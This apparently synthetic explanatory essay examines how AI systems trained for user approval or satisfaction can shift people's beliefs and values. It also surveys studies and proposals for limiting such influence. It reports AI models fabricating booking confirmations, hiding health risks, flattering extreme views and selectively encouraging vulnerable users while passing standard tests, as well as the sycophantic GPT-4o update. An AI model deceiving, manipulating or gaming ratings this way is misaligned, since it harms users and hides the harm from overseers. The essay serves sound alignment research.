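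The objectives all fail because the scores don't show which changes are good. Bob's numbers would also fit a child who hates the first violin lesson and loves all the later ones, and many parents would want a teacher to get the child through that first lesson. The most cautious objective rules out both the violin lessons and the conspiracy theories, because in each case the person would object under one of the two outlooks. More data about what people want at each moment would not solve this, since the system in the model already has perfect knowledge of what they want. Carroll and colleagues are not entirely pessimistic, though, noting that people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

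### The cheapest route to approval

The "cognitive state" in this model includes anything that affects how a person judges an outcome, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. Grouping these together keeps the mathematics simple but hides which of them the system changes. If terminal values are harder to change than beliefs and tastes, a system trained for approval will probably change mostly beliefs and tastes.

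Another of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than reminding her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food and feeling content. She may care about her health as much as before but now believe that fast food is less harmful than she used to think.

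As an invented example, suppose Alice's approval of a meal plan is the weight she gives to health multiplied by the benefit she expects, and that it starts at 4 × 2 = 8. An assistant can raise it to 12 by increasing the expected benefit from 2 to 3 or the weight from 4 to 6. If one conversation can raise the expected benefit by 1 but the weight by only 0.2, changing her belief takes one conversation and changing her value takes ten. Even if nothing could change the weight, the assistant would still need only one conversation to raise her approval to 12. So firm values don't protect Alice's choices much if her beliefs are easy to change.

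Caring strongly about something can even make a person easier to influence. Each extra point of expected benefit raises Alice's approval by 4, but would raise it by 8 if she cared about health twice as much. Similarly, parents who would do anything to protect a child have a strong reason to act on a false warning about a vaccine.

Over a long enough horizon, changing the value could take fewer conversations than changing the belief. About half the effect of the 2020 fact-checks was gone after two weeks or so. If Alice's new belief faded that fast, the assistant would need about half a conversation every fortnight to restore it. After 18 fortnights, or a little over eight months, it would have spent 1 + 18 × 0.5 = 10 conversations, as many as changing the value would have taken. If the new value lasted without further conversations, a system with a longer horizon than that would need fewer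 conversations to change the value than to maintain the belief. Rokeach's students still ranked equality higher more than a year after a single session, so such a lasting change is possible. But nobody has shown that an AI system can change a terminal value that durably.

### Manipulation learned from users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. It learned to generate false confirmations that the booking had succeeded, or questions about whether the user really wanted to make the trip. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking,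 and the model learned to leave out the bad consequences. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage drug use in users who wanted to hear it was fine.

The model could also restrict this behaviour to the users it worked on. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage them and still gave the others sensible advice. An average over all users would barely show the problem, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect it.

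Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. Adding examples of safe behaviour made little difference in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data.

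These effects appeared in conversations of only one or two exchanges. Conversations of up to ten exchanges made training unstable and did not clearly increase the harm. The experiments therefore show that harm can arise even over short horizons, but they do not test whether a system would learn to change someone slowly over months. The users were also simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that the setting with harmful advice was unrealistic, so the results show what this kind of training can produce but not how often it happens in products.

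None of the tricks required a change in terminal values. The false booking and the silence about the dangers of smoking changed beliefs, and the political flattery left users' opinions unchanged. This fits the idea that a system takes the easiest route to reward, but a simulated user in a two-step conversation has hardly any values to change, so the experiment could not have found much change in them.

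A similar problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The small group of users who tested the update before release had seemed to like it, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it's unclear how much the ratings contributed, but the episode shows that users in a short test can approve of an update that makes a model worse.

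### Users who hand over their judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations for three risks: the chatbot distorting users' beliefs, users handing their value judgements over to it, and users letting it make or carry out personal decisions for them.

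Severe cases of each risk occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Severe distortion of beliefs was the most common, at 0.076%. When less severe cases are included, at least one of the risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In a moderate case of handing over value judgements, a user might regularly ask the chatbot whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user might say they trust only the chatbot's ethical guidance. Sometimes the chatbot called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user cared about.

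Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%), and of actions against the user's own values in about 270 (0.018%). In some of these, users had sent a message that the chatbot wrote and later regretted it because it did not sound like them. They found no case in which a user had clearly made a value judgement that was not their own.

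This finding is weak evidence that AI systems change beliefs more readily than values, because the method could hardly have detected a change in values. The researchers identified misplaced judgements by signs such as regret or resentment, but someone whose values have changed has no reason to regret a judgement that fits the new ones. A single conversation also reveals little about what a person valued six months earlier.

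The classifier is another source of uncertainty. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human's rating on all but those the human rated severe.

The most worrying result is that, in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a system on such ratings could teach it to accept the role of moral judge. This is only a correlation, though, and people in distress may have been grateful for any support. Risky conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the data don't show whether the chatbot, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

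A person can hand over a judgement to an AI system without acquiring a new value. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to forgive her sister may already care about loyalty and want to know what it requires. If she accepts the answer, she has formed a belief about what her own value implies. But if she asks every time, she gets little practice in working out what matters to her, and the chatbot's priorities could gradually replace hers.

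### Well-being instead of approval

It seems safer to reward a system for improving people's lives than for getting them to press a button, but well-being is hard to measure, and the most common measures depend on what people say about themselves.

Satisfaction can rise because people get more of what they want or because they want less. Suppose someone has six of the ten things they want, and we measure their satisfaction as the share they have, which is 60%. Helping them get two more raises it to 80%. Persuading them to stop wanting the four they lack raises it to 100%, and may be easier.

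The social theorist Jon Elster discussed this kind of adjustment in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Wants that shrink to fit what is available are called adaptive preferences. Elster distinguished this unnoticed change from deliberately giving up a want.

The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as bad or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although the widows were probably no healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in Andhra Pradesh who were badly nourished and had no reliable clean water, but felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to expect better. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that one should also ask about people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually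 able to do and be, such as staying healthy, getting an education and taking part in politics.

These women may still have wanted to be healthy but believed that their condition was normal or that nothing could be done about it. The anger that followed the programme fits this explanation, because information can correct such a belief quickly. If so, adaptive preferences are often beliefs that look like values, and a system rewarded for satisfaction could produce them through reassurance alone.

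People aren't always worse off for wanting less. A runner who can no longer run may come to love chess, and few people would call that a mistake. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences that people endorse on reflection. So a measure that counted every lowered ambition as harm would also be wrong.

Happiness and ambition can also conflict, as they do for the would-be poet. A system rewarded for his happiness would steer him away from poetry, and one rewarded for fulfilling his ambition would make him miserable. Either reward could be described as a measure of his well-being. The choice of measure matters in practice too, since the religious lessons in the Philippines raised household incomes without making people more satisfied.

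Measures of well-being also differ in how easily persuasion alone can raise them. This is a rough ranking, from the easiest to the hardest:

| Measure | How a system could raise it without improving the person's life |
|---|---|
| Rating straight after a conversation | Flattery, or a false report of success |
| Mood during the day | Distraction and reassurance |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | Lower expectations, or comparison with people who are worse off |
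| Share of wants fulfilled | Talking the person out of difficult wants |
| Self-reported health or friendship | Changing what the person thinks is normal |
| Medical tests, or time spent with friends | Hardly by talk alone, but perhaps by nagging |
| Capabilities | Hardly by talk alone, but somebody else has to decide which ones count |

The measures near the bottom are harder to cheat but also less personal. Someone who chooses to work through the night on a novel may have worse blood pressure but prefer that life. A sensible system would probably combine several measures and treat a rise in satisfaction with suspicion if nothing else had improved. It should also collect ratings weeks later, when a false report of success will no longer fool the user, although a change in the user's expectations may persist.

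A system's own explanations are not a reliable check. When Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before answering, the model almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, even in cases they had designed to make this difficult. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't prove that the model had a theory of the user's welfare. But it shows that a model can justify its answers in terms of well-being while its training rewards something else.

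### Which changes are legitimate?

The way a change of values came about may show whether it is acceptable, even if the outcome can't. The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann takes this approach in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), which argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann proposes judging legitimacy by how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

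Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One man is bored at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he keeps listening until he enjoys it. Another person joins a cult that worships jazz, and the cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Of these two, only the man who chose to keep listening had control of the process. A third person comes to love jazz through videos that a recommender system keeps showing them, and Ammann regards this case as unclear.

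The test has an advantage over the eight objectives because it can separate Bob from the violin pupil without requiring a judgment about whether conspiracy theories are worse than music. It also separates Chinese thought reform, which prisoners could not leave, from the Unification Church's workshops, which most people did leave. That makes the church's recruitment more legitimate, though not necessarily honest.

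The test works poorly for changes that people don't notice. In the experiment where a neutral chatbot briefly moved people towards achievement and independence, participants could end the conversation, but nobody had told them that their priorities were shifting, so being able to stop was of little use to them. The test also works poorly for children, who don't direct their own upbringing, and for people who deliberately commit themselves to something they can't easily leave.

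A change can also remove the wish to reverse it. Bob can switch the system off at any time, but after the first step he no longer wants to. A stricter version of the test would require that people know about the likely change in advance, agree to it, and get regular breaks from the system's influence. Developers could then check how many people choose not to return. This check would work better for temporary changes, because a break would not undo lasting ones.

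### Limits on the size and speed of influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose to limit how much. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they give beliefs and preferences separate variables. They divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Under their proposal, a system should improve people's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, within several constraints.

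The constraint on influence compares the person's expected preferences with a baseline, such as how those preferences would have developed with little or no intervention. It limits both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose someone would have rated achievement 4.0 every month without the system, but rates it 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 over three months with it. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their sum is 0.6. If the limits are 0.3 for any one month and 1.0 in total, this is allowed. A fourth month at 4.3 would bring the total to 0.9, and a fifth would bring it to 1.2, which exceeds the limit.

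Adding up the gaps usefully makes lasting changes count for more than passing ones. However, Kanwal and Tran describe the monthly limit as a limit on speed, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline, so the system could move the person by the full 0.3 in the first month. To limit speed, they would need to cap how much the gap grows each month.

The formula also compares averages, which can hide large effects. If a system were equally likely to make a person much more or much less ambitious, the expected change would be zero. Williams's model treated 2% of users badly and the rest well, which shows why developers should check the most affected users as well as the average.

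Since a system can win approval by changing beliefs instead of values, a limit on changes in preferences would not be enough. Kanwal and Tran add a rule that a system must not increase the factual errors on which preferences depend. This useful rule would forbid the false booking, but a system could still choose which errors to correct. If a customer overestimates both the benefits and the risks of a subscription, a sales assistant could correct only the overestimate of the risks. None of the customer's beliefs would become less accurate, but the customer would be more likely to buy.

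Another constraint requires that people endorse what happened, judged by their final preferences. On its own, it would allow Bob's conversion for the same reason that scoring by the final outlook does, so the other constraints have to rule that out. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide where existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. A programme for former terrorists, for example, is supposed to change people more than doing nothing would. Kanwal and Tran also leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits, and they have not tested the proposal on people.

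### Telling moral change from noise

All these proposals require someone to notice that a person's values have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) show in *Moral Change or Noise?* how hard that is even over a couple of weeks. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, based on eight facts such as how many children each had and how long each had waited. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Six of the cases came up twice in every session, in a different order and layout so that participants would not recognize them.

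When a case was repeated, people gave a different answer from their usual one between 6% and 20% of the time, on average. They were less consistent when the case was hard, with several facts in favour of each patient. Computer models trained on people's choices predicted the least consistent participants much worse than the most consistent ones, with an error rate 16 percentage points higher under the main method.

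Some participants came to rely on fewer facts as the study went on. They may have thought about the problem and decided what mattered most, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't separate these explanations, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

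Asking a third time, as in the surveys about abortion, would help separate lasting changes from slips. But it can't show whether a lasting change came from reflection, boredom with the task or an AI system's influence.

Noise also makes influence harder to detect. If people change 10% of their answers anyway, nobody could tell from one user's record that a chatbot had changed another 2%. A developer could measure the average influence by randomly giving some users a different version of the system and comparing the groups, without having to explain any individual's change of mind.

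### The case against freezing values

People often have good reasons to change their values, so stopping AI systems from changing them at all may not be the safest policy. Parents, converts and retired people may come to care about things they couldn't have appreciated before, and a society that had kept its values from 1800 would still accept slavery. Those who think terminal values can't change will describe some of these cases as changes of belief, but a system that prevented them would do harm either way.

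Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, simulate what might happen if personal assistants held people to their past values. Each simulated person has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of their values and pulls them towards it. Meanwhile the society around them changes, and with it the values that suit it best. For one person and one assistant, in a society that changes at a steady rate, the person ends up this many steps behind:

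(pull + assistant's learning rate) / (assistant's learning rate × person's learning rate)

With the paper's default settings, the person's learning rate is 0.05, and the assistant's pull and the rate at which it updates its estimate are both 0.1. The person is then 0.2 / 0.005 = 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull and 100 if its pull is 0.4. If the pull stays at 0.1 but the assistant updates its estimate five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps.

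People in the simulation use the assistant more when it seems to share their values. This can trap the person and the assistant in agreement while both fall behind. Flattery makes this worse, because people don't notice that the assistant's picture of them is out of date.

The simulation makes the argument for value lock-in precise, but it can't show that lock-in will happen, because Tomašev and colleagues assume that assistants pull people towards the past. They also assume that people benefit most from the values that suit their current society, though they acknowledge that resisting a society can sometimes be a moral duty. For children who grew up under the Nazis, an assistant that slowed their adaptation to their society could have done a great deal of good in 1935, but harm after 1945 by slowing their recovery.

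The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, proposes a compromise in which people's choices give some weight to their past, present and future values. This avoids both freezing values and judging everything by the latest ones, but the result depends on the weights. Over three steps, constant exposure to conspiracy theories scores −300 by Bob's original outlook and +300 by his altered one, so the scores cancel out if the two outlooks get equal weight. If each outlook is weighted by how long he holds it, the altered one gets twice the weight and the system should convert him. A system that can change people's outlooks can then also change the weights, unless someone fixes them in advance.
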